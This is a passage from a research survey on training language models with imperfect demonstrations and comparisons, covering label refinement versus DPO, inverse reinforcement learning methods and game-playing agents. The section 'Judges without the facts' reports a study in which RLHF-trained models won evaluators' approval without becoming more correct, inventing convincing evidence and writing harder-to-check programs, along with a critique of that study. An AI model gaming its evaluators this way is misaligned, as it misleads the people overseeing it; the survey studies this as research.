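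The researchers trained two supervisors from the same small pre-trained model. The first learned from correct demonstrations and then answered new prompts. Its answers, including the mistakes, became the student's demonstrations. The second learned to pick the better of two answers. Each of its training pairs contained a correct demonstration and a worse answer from a partly trained version of the first supervisor.

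The experiments covered three tasks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. BIRD involves writing database queries, which the researchers scored by running them. SaferPaca mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that the model should refuse, and GPT-4o scored the answers against reference answers. In each experiment, a smaller model supervised a larger one. The pairs had 2 and 7 billion parameters or 7 and 70 billion on GSM8K, 2 and 70 billion on BIRD, and 2 and 7 billion on SaferPaca.

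In all four settings, the student trained with SFT on the flawed demonstrations did better than its supervisor but much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, because it had learned some of the supervisor's errors. Several rounds of DPO, which should have closed part of that gap, helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the student worse. In each round, the student wrote two answers to every prompt, the small judge picked one, and the student trained on that comparison.

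To find out whether the demonstrations or the judgments caused the failure, Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge on GSM8K with an oracle that checked answers against the correct ones. DPO then improved the student, which had first been trained on flawed demonstrations, so flawed demonstrations alone don't stop DPO from working.

### Why no KL penalty fits

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to $\beta$, the strength of DPO's KL penalty. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better results with the oracle, but with the small judge, low values made the student worse than it had been after SFT, and only a narrow range of fairly high values gave any improvement. This is over-optimization, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the penalty here keeps the student close to the SFT model, which has learned the errors in the demonstrations, so a penalty strong enough to protect against the judge's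 mistakes also preserves those errors.

A small calculation shows why the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose every question has one right and one wrong answer, and the SFT model gives the right one 70% of the time. If a judge prefers the right answer with probability $p$, the ideal RLHF policy's odds of giving the right answer are the SFT model's odds multiplied by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$.

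Two hypothetical judges are each right in 53% of comparisons overall. The steady judge is right 53% of the time on every question. The lopsided judge is right 60% of the time on 65% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy after training with the steady judge | Accuracy after training with the lopsided judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 66% |

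A weaker penalty always helps with the steady judge, because the errors average out over many comparisons. With the lopsided judge, the model gains at most about two points. A weak penalty leaves it worse than it started, and it learns to give the wrong answer to almost every question the judge tends to get wrong.

The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons. Real datasets are limited, and with them even random errors hurt training. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that flipping a random 20% of labels lowered DPO's performance on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.7%. Known methods can help with random flips, but Ye and colleagues expect them to help less in their setting, because small models and hurried people make systematic errors, which come from faulty reasoning or bias.

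### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

The paper's alternative, *iterative label refinement* (ILR), uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead of training the policy directly on the comparisons. One round goes as follows.

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves and train a separate model on each half by SFT.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on. On its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.
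3. Show the judge each new answer beside the existing demonstration. In the experiments with small models, the judge saw only pairs that clearly differed, for example in their final answer.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it in place of the demonstration, but replace no more than 15% of the dataset per round. If more new answers win, start with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Train a fresh copy of the original pre-trained model on the revised dataset by SFT.

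A poor judge can still improve the data. Suppose that 30% of the demonstrations and 37% of the new answers are right, independently of each other. The new answer alone is right in 26% of pairs, and the demonstration alone in 19%. Without the cap, a judge who is right 60% of the time would replace a wrong demonstration with a right answer in about 16% of pairs, and a right demonstration with a wrong answer in about 8%.

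Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with the student's new answers without using a judge. By this arithmetic, the change should have helped, since the new answers are better on average. Even an unreliable judge therefore contributed something that the student could not supply alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that the drop may be due to *model collapse*, the decline that can follow when models train on uncurated model output.

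ILR did better than DPO in all four settings. Its gains were modest, at less than ten percentage points in every setting. On GSM8K, they were larger with the 70-billion-parameter student than with the 7-billion one, for which they were less than five points. The demonstrations became more accurate from round to round, and with the oracle as judge, their accuracy approached or passed that of a model trained on correct demonstrations.

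After a single round, ILR had moved the student much further from the original SFT model than DPO had, as measured by KL divergence, without the damage that DPO did at low $\beta$. This is probably because a wrong judgment does limited harm in ILR. At worst, it adds one bad demonstration, of a kind that the student already writes, to the thousands used for SFT. In DPO, the policy can keep moving in the direction of the wrong judgment. Because ILR trains a fresh model each time, errors from the old demonstrations can also disappear once the judge has removed them from the data.

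That explanation is an inference, because ILR and DPO differ in several other ways. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that comparing SFT with reinforcement learning can confuse the effect of the training objective with the effect of the data. Here the data differ too, because ILR uses only the judge's most confident choices whenever the cap applies. ILR's comparisons may also be easier to judge. In the first round, one answer in every pair comes from the small supervisor, whose early drafts were the losing answers in the judge's training. For DPO, both answers come from the larger student, whose answers were not in that training. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, and leave open whether PPO with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

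### The same test with hurried people

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small models with paid workers. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, spending one to two minutes on each answer and 30 seconds to a minute on each comparison. DPO and ILR each received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds. The student was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and GPT-4o scored the results.

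Some of the demonstrations were plainly wrong. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, which is a machine-learning method, described a natural forest missing from maps. A worker who compared that answer with the model's chose the model's. In both rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better in more than 20% of comparisons, although they chose it less often in the second round.

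ILR improved steadily, even though it could replace at most 100 demonstrations per round. DPO improved slowly with a strong penalty, while with a weak one it improved quickly and then stopped. Ye and colleagues collected comparisons for only one value of $\beta$ and reused them for the others, so the other runs trained partly on responses from a different policy, which may have held them back.

The human study's results look most like those of the simulations with flawed demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons. Choosing between two answers to an everyday instruction seems fairly easy, even in a hurry. The study is therefore good evidence that people can use comparisons to correct for demonstrations they didn't have time to write well. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when people can't tell which answer is better.

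### Judges without the facts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied harder judgments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then PPO on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. They ran the reading task with two different reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

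Paid evaluators then checked outputs from the models before and after PPO. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The last column covers questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
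| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that in the first row's setting, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. After PPO, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

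Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identified a serious problem with these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passage at all. Under these conditions, a policy can improve only how correct its answers sound. When they reran the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of their answers.

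They then repeated the general-preferences version with Llama 3.1, full passages for both the policy and the reward model, and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they used the new model but shortened the passages as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

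Wen and colleagues reply in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such cuts are common in training software. They add that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text. Some people are in that situation, but the evaluators in their study did have the passage. The experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence about the narrower case in which the judge can't see the facts that make an answer right. In that case, optimising for the judge's approval made wrong answers harder to catch.

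### Why weakly ordered pairs still worked

DPO failed with the small judge that Ye and colleagues used, but it worked for Geng and colleagues, who used no judge. Other researchers have had success with weak judges. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, argue for using small models as annotators. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that training on a small model's most confident labels produced a better model than training on a full set of human labels. According to the paper's project page, *CW-PO* (2026), the small model first learns from human labels on part of a preference dataset and then labels the rest.

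| Experiment | What decides the order | Who wrote the responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Check of the final answer | The student | Large gains with an SFT term |
| Geng and colleagues | Size of the model that wrote each response | Mostly two other models | Gains of several points |
| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* | Small model's confident choices | Existing dataset | Better than human labels |
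| Ye and colleagues, DPO | All choices of a small judge | The student | Little or no gain |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward without the passage, or two simple tests | The student | More approval, no more correctness |

Label accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The two Qwen2.5 models that Geng and colleagues used scored 77.7% and 66.2% on GSM8K. If their errors are independent, the larger model is right in only 64% of the cases where exactly one of them solves the problem. The true figure is higher if both tend to fail on the same problems, but the labels still contained many errors.

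Pang and colleagues' student wrote its own responses and improved a great deal, so that isn't a problem in itself either. The trouble seems to come from combining the student's own responses with a judge that makes systematic errors. When a larger and a smaller model write the responses, the chosen ones are better on average before anyone judges them. Two samples from the same student have no such gap, so the student can learn about quality only from the judge. Repeated rounds make this worse, because the student writes more of whatever the judge overrates, and the judge then rewards it again. With a fixed dataset from two other models, the student can't seek out the judge's mistakes, although it can still learn those models' style, as Curci and colleagues found.

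This account is an inference from experiments that differ in their tasks, models and training settings. A test of it would need to use one student and one set of prompts, and hold label accuracy constant while varying the source of the responses and the pattern of the errors. It would also need to account separately for the judge's confidence. ILR and the method that beat human labels both rely on the choices the judge is most confident in, while Ye and colleagues' DPO runs used all of the judge's choices, so filtering by confidence might have helped DPO too.

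The starting models also differed, as Geng and colleagues' main student had already learned from strong models' answers, whereas Ye and colleagues' had learned from a weak model's mistakes. Ye and colleagues tested three combinations of supervision, but none paired good demonstrations with bad judgments. The closest test of that pairing is in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward instead of comparisons. For some of the training problems, Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the key with the model's most common wrong answer, so that the reward encouraged that mistake.

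Corrupting up to 30% of the problems did little harm in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% were corrupted. Llama models, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles, did worse once 50% of the problems were corrupted. On mathematics, Llama learned the false answers nearly as fast as the true ones. Even when its answers were right, its reasoning often didn't support them.

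Rahman and colleagues then gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model better demonstrations before reinforcement learning. They ran SFT on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning that led to a correct answer or only the final solution. The model trained on full reasoning improved during reinforcement learning on just eight problems, and also when the reward was agreement with the majority of its own answers, while the model trained on final solutions made no substantial progress in either case. When 70% of the answer key was corrupted, full reasoning helped only a version of the model that had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

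## Experiments that turn demonstrations into a reward

SFT trains a model to reproduce demonstrations token by token. Another approach is to infer a reward from the demonstrations and train the model on that reward. The model writes its own answers during this training, and it may reach a good answer in a way that no demonstration shows.

### A critic and a policy in alternation

Inverse reinforcement learning for language models has the same aim as SFT, which is to make the demonstrations probable. It adds the condition that the policy must be the ideal RLHF policy for some reward $r$. If $y_E$ is a demonstration, the log-probability of $y_E$ under that policy is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_E\mid x)+r(x,y_E)/\beta-\log Z(x)$. Its gradient with respect to the reward's parameters $\phi$ is

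$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r(x,y_E)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the ideal policy. The second term comes from $Z(x)$, which sums over all responses. To make the demonstration more likely, training therefore raises its reward and lowers the reward of whatever the policy writes. Nobody has compared the two answers, but the update treats the demonstration as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected.

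In practice, training alternates between the reward model, called the critic, and the policy. The critic learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's latest answers, and the policy learns to score well with the critic, usually under a KL penalty. This approach is called *adversarial imitation*. Its best-known form is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a 2016 method from research on control. Once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the two terms in the critic's update cancel on average and the reward stops changing.

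Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, replaced the critic with the same substitution that DPO uses. Their method, SPIN, minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_E\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_E\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad y'\sim\pi_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model from the previous round, which generates the rejected answer and is also the reference model. This is the DPO loss with demonstrations in place of judgments.

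In one of the paper's examples, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration's answer is that buses have historically been the most popular, with a caveat about lacking current data. The model's answer is that 55% use cars. It is labeled as rejected only because the model wrote it. It is probably closer to the truth, even if its figure is invented, because most commuters in English cities outside London drive.

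SPIN still helped a good deal on average. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on 200,000 conversations, and reused 50,000 of them. More SFT left the scores flat or lower, but SPIN raised the average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, comparable to the result of DPO on 62,000 additional comparisons. They prove that the loss reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution matches the demonstrators', and acknowledge that a fixed set of human data therefore limits how well the model can perform.

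### The reward inside supervised fine-tuning

A model trained by SFT already contains a reward for every token, as Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove. Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ the next token. The network gives each token a score $Q(s,a)$, and the token's log-probability is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. If $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, define the implied reward as $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$. Then

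$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

Over a whole response, the values of the intermediate texts cancel, and the value of a finished text is zero. This leaves

$$\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0)$$

SFT maximises the left side. The right side is the demonstrator's total reward minus $V(s_0)$, the most any policy could earn from the prompt $s_0$ if it also received a bonus for randomness. Maximising that difference is a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with no discounting and no penalty on the size of the reward. The two objectives are therefore the same, and the log-probabilities of the SFT model equal its implied reward up to potential shaping.

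The proof alone doesn't provide a way to improve the model, because the policy that maximises this reward plus the randomness bonus is the SFT model itself. Using the log-probabilities as a reward without the bonus creates another problem. They are never positive, so short responses tend to score higher. The paper's solution is to subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

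$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards the SFT model, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{half}})^{1/\beta}$, so this training moves the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it. For example, if the second half of SFT doubled a response's probability, then at $\beta=1$ this training doubles it again, relative to responses whose probability did not change.

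The researchers tested this on four pre-trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations and no new prompts. On three chat benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to the SFT models 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% for SPIN. When the researchers removed the halfway checkpoint from their own method, its range fell to 40% to 51%, so the raw log-probabilities were a poor reward.

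Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had derived a similar relation from the other direction. They rewrote IQLearn, an inverse reinforcement learning method, as SFT with a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

The expression inside the squared brackets is the implied reward, where $\gamma$ discounts the future. The penalty therefore discourages large rewards for single tokens. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary SFT. This version needs neither a critic nor new answers from the model.

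*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared SFT, IQLearn and GAIL on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and also tested IQLearn on a PaLM 2 model. The tasks included summarisation, translation and school mathematics. IQLearn improved task scores slightly, most clearly in mathematics, and made the outputs more varied. It also avoided the overfitting that SFT showed on small sets of news summaries. GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from a model already trained with SFT and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. For the largest T5 model, an update took 1.0 seconds with SFT and 1.4 seconds with IQLearn. GAIL also took 1.4 seconds, plus 1.8 seconds to generate answers.

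Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the implied rewards could rank a model's own outputs. They calculated the rank correlation between each output's total reward and its score on a standard measure of quality.

| Task | Reward from IQLearn | Reward from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

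The SFT reward had almost no relation to quality. The IQLearn models in this test had also trained on some of their own outputs, which was important for consistent correlations. A reward inferred only from good examples doesn't rank the model's typical mistakes accurately, possibly because those examples don't contain them.

### Reasoning that nobody demonstrated

Demonstrations often contain an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. SFT on such demonstrations doesn't teach a model to reason before it answers. Maximising the probability of the expert's answer after reasoning would require summing over every chain of reasoning the model could write, which is infeasible. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum with a critic that is given only the answers.

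The method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons and then answers a question. As the critic, it sees that answer beside the expert's, reasons about the two, and either picks the one it attributes to the expert or declares a tie. In a typical setting for mathematics, the critic earns 1 point for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, while the policy earns 1 point when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic therefore does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without that option, a critic facing a perfect imitator could only guess, and the policy's reward would be random.

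The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad set of mathematics problems. The third task was writing poetry, and GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's. The iterative DPO runs worked much like SPIN, with the expert's answer always chosen over the model's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B: accuracy | DeepMath, 7B: accuracy | Poetry, 7B: wins against the expert |
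|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO did much better than both SFT and iterative DPO, although all three used the same expert answers. On Countdown it came close to training with an automatic checker. Much of the gain seems to come from learning to use reasoning. Allowing more tokens did not improve the SFT model's accuracy on Countdown, but it raised RARO's from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. RARO's models also learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack.

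The critic also learned something about correctness. When Cai and colleagues used it to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. All 16 answers came from the same model, so the critic couldn't pick winners by looking for the expert's style. In mathematics, a critic can tell the expert's answer from a wrong one largely by working out which is right. Poetry has no comparable test of correctness, and the model lost most of its comparisons with the expert in that domain.

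### A reward made of eight features

A critic that can use any difference between two texts may learn to tell who wrote them rather than which is better. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) limits this risk by giving the critic only eight numbers per response. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, one is length, and the other five describe the mix of topics. The critic is a logistic regression on 44 terms, made up of these features, their squares and their products, so readers can see what it rewards from its coefficients.

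The demonstrations were 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children, and each audience had its own critic. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with this method, called PARED, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the trained model's responses with the original model's.

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| SFT, then DPO with demonstrations over the model's answers | 82.0% |
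| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the two ratings alone | 73.8% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% |

PARED worked best after SFT, so the inferred reward added something that copying the same demonstrations did not. Its lead over DPO could be due to chance. Maximising the two ratings directly made the SFT model worse, which suggests that the critic's weighting of the features matters. But the order reversed for Gemma 3-4B, where maximising the ratings directly reached 75.9% and PARED reached 61.8%.

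The critic was better at telling demonstrations from model responses than at picking out good responses. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, it scored a random demonstration above a random model response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 responses, its choice beat a randomly picked one in only 58% of comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 responses may have been too similar for selection to help much.

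The readable coefficients also showed that a critic trained once and then frozen gave length positive coefficients, so the model could raise its reward by writing longer responses. The SFT model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, far above the demonstrators' 532, and by the end the critic rated a demonstration above a model response only 7.6% of the time. When the critic kept training on the policy's recent responses, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the frozen critic. With length removed from the features, the frozen and retrained critics led to similar win rates of 83.7% and 84.6%.

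### Learning from both signals at once

Demonstrations and comparisons can train the same reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, maximise a weighted sum of two log-likelihoods:

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_r(y_E\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

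The policy $\pi_r$ maximizes the current reward under a KL penalty, so training alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy. Each reward update increases the demonstration's reward relative to that of a fresh answer from the policy, and the chosen response's reward relative to that of the rejected one. Once the reward model has learned a comparison, that comparison has less effect on later updates, while the effect of a demonstration does not fade.

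The weight $w_1$ is meant to reflect how much data there is of each kind. If every demonstration and every comparison counts once, $w_1$ is the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons. Li and colleagues show the benefit of joint training with an example of two equally good answers. Suppose 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but one answer happens to win six of ten comparisons. SFT followed by RLHF at $\beta=1$ gives that answer 60%, because the small, noisy sample of comparisons has its full effect on the policy. Joint training pools the demonstrations and comparisons and gives it 56/110, or 51%.

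Pooling is less attractive when one answer is better than the other. If demonstrators write the better answer 75% of the time and judges prefer it 75% of the time, the joint policy also gives it 75% of the time. RLHF multiplies the two 3-to-1 odds to get 9 to 1, so it gives the better answer 90% of the time. Joint training better estimates how people choose, but RLHF gives more good answers in this case.

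In the largest experiment, the researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. The table shows averages on six benchmarks.

| Training | Data | Average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | Demonstrations | 59.46 |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 60.35 |
| DPO | Comparisons | 63.19 |
| DPO with an SFT term | Both | 64.29 |
| DPO with a SPIN term | Both | 64.50 |
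| Joint reward and policy | Both | 64.75 |

All three methods that used both demonstrations and comparisons beat those that used only one. But learning an explicit reward improved on DPO with an SFT term by less than half a point, too little to justify the added complexity. SPIN gained only 0.9 points, while Chen and colleagues reported a gain of 5.0 from a similar starting model.

The useful weight was also far below the $w_1$ of about 3.4 that would come from counting each example once. For DPO with an SFT term, Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the average score rose as the weight fell, from 63.46 to 63.80 to 64.28. Plain DPO, which is equivalent to a weight of zero, scored 63.19. It seems unlikely that a weight of 0.0001 could add a whole point, so some of these differences probably have other causes.

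The reward models give more direct evidence. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the joint reward model averaged 72.63, compared with 71.15 for one trained on comparisons alone. The joint model's advantage came entirely from reasoning, where it scored 76.75, compared with 69.22. It scored about one point lower on each of the two chat categories and nearly the same on safety.

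Li and colleagues also tested data of unequal quality, taking demonstrations for three simulated robots from a well-trained agent and comparisons from weaker ones. For the hopping robot, the demonstrations earned an average of 3,560 points, the chosen runs 3,025 and the rejected runs 2,345. RLHF failed to improve on its starting policy, which had imitated the demonstrations. Joint training overtook RLHF despite starting from a random policy. A test on film reviews gave similar results. In that test, the joint reward model's scores for its own policy's outputs also stayed closer to the true scores, as one would expect of a reward model that keeps training on the policy's latest outputs.

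In both tests, the demonstrations were better than both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparisons. Li and colleagues did not test weak demonstrations with comparisons between better responses. In that case, the demonstration term would keep lowering the reward for the policy's answers even when they were better than the demonstrations. The natural remedy would be to reduce $w_1$ as the policy improves.

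### When the model overtakes the demonstrator

Zeng and colleagues state that these methods assume expert data are of high quality and should therefore be preferred. The example of answers A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, shows what happens once the model's answers are better than the demonstrations. A critic trained perfectly on equal numbers of demonstrations and model answers gives each answer a log-odds score of $\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's distribution and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's. Suppose the model already writes A 90% of the time.

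| Answer | True reward | Demonstrator | Model | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | +1.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | +1.5 |

The model averages 1.88 and the demonstrator 1.58, but the critic ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order. Training on its scores makes the model write B and C more often until it is as bad as the demonstrator. Answer D would get the lowest score of all, because the demonstrator can't write it and so it must have come from the model. RARO's tie option doesn't prevent this, because a tie gives the model a reward of 0.6, while an answer that the critic identifies as too good to be the demonstrator's gets no reward.

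A reward over general features avoids the problem only if the critic stops learning. Suppose the one feature is a helpfulness rating, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If demonstrations average 7 and the model's responses average 5, the critic's best coefficient is $7-5=+2$, and a frozen critic keeps rewarding helpfulness past 7. If the model reaches 9 and the critic retrains on its new responses, the coefficient becomes $7-9=-2$, and the critic penalises helpfulness. When PARED retrains the critic, it gives the initial data half the weight, which delays the reversal. But PARED also uses squared terms, so the critic can still learn to treat ratings on either side of 7 as signs that the model wrote the response.

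Retraining the critic also stopped the model from writing ever longer responses. It removes both excess length and excess helpfulness, because the critic has no information about which of them people would want. A frozen critic is safer when its features are hard to exploit, as the results without the length feature suggest. Even then, the information about quality comes from the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which are a judge's opinions. A feature-based reward can therefore take the model beyond the demonstrator mainly because it already contains this second kind of signal.

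None of these experiments shows a language model surpassing its demonstrators. RARO's poems won a quarter of their comparisons with the experts' poems, and its mathematics demonstrations were correct answers, so the model could not surpass them. Wiliński and colleagues mainly compare their trained model with the original small model, not with GPT-5.1, which wrote the demonstrations. The agents that Brown and colleagues trained on Atari games beat their best demonstrations, but that method started from a ranking of the demonstrations. The ranking showed which differences between players led to a higher score, so the reward could extend that trend past the best player. A critic trained only on the assumption that every demonstration beats every model answer has no ranking from which to learn such a trend.

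## Experiments that fade demonstrations out during reinforcement learning

Without demonstrations to imitate, a model may never find good behaviour, but if it keeps imitating them, it has trouble surpassing the demonstrators. A possible solution is to weight demonstrations heavily early in training and reduce their weight as the model improves. The usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning does this abruptly. Researchers have also tried more gradual schedules, starting with games, where the score measures how good the learner and its demonstrators are.

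### Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine games using both demonstrations and comparisons, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Each agent first imitated between three and nine playthroughs by an expert games tester. It then played for 50 million steps, learning from a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. Throughout training, an extra loss term pushed the agent to value the expert's action above the alternatives. This term requires a record of the expert's actions, whereas the T-REX method of Brown and colleagues needs only recordings of the play.

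In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. The last column of the table is for agents that also learned from extra comparisons in which a clip of the expert was always marked as better than a clip of the agent.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
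| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations made a large difference in the first three games and in the ninth, Hero. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of precise moves before scoring. An agent that explores at random never gets that far, so its clips all look equally bad and it learns nothing from comparing them. In these games, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was enough to improve the results significantly.

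In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations hurt the agents' performance. The agents beat the expert under every condition, so imitating the expert made them drive worse. Extra comparisons raised the score only for agents that had no demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues therefore tried phasing out the imitation term during training. This improved the results in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They list it among their unsuccessful ideas and give no figures, but the table suggests an explanation. In Enduro the agent had overtaken the expert, while in Montezuma's Revenge it still scored less than a tenth of what the expert did, so it had much more to learn from the demonstrations. A schedule based only on training time doesn't account for this difference.

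### Go and Diplomacy

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play and later won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

The two programs also differed in their networks and search methods, so this margin doesn't measure how much starting from human games reduced playing strength. DeepMind ran a closer test by training a network like AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the one trained by self-play overtook it in playing strength within a day. This shows the limit of pure imitation, but not that imitation followed by self-play would have ended up weaker than self-play alone.

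Go suits self-play for two reasons. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce a useful comparison, unlike a random player of Montezuma's Revenge. And because one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads in principle to a strategy that, on average, doesn't lose to any opponent.

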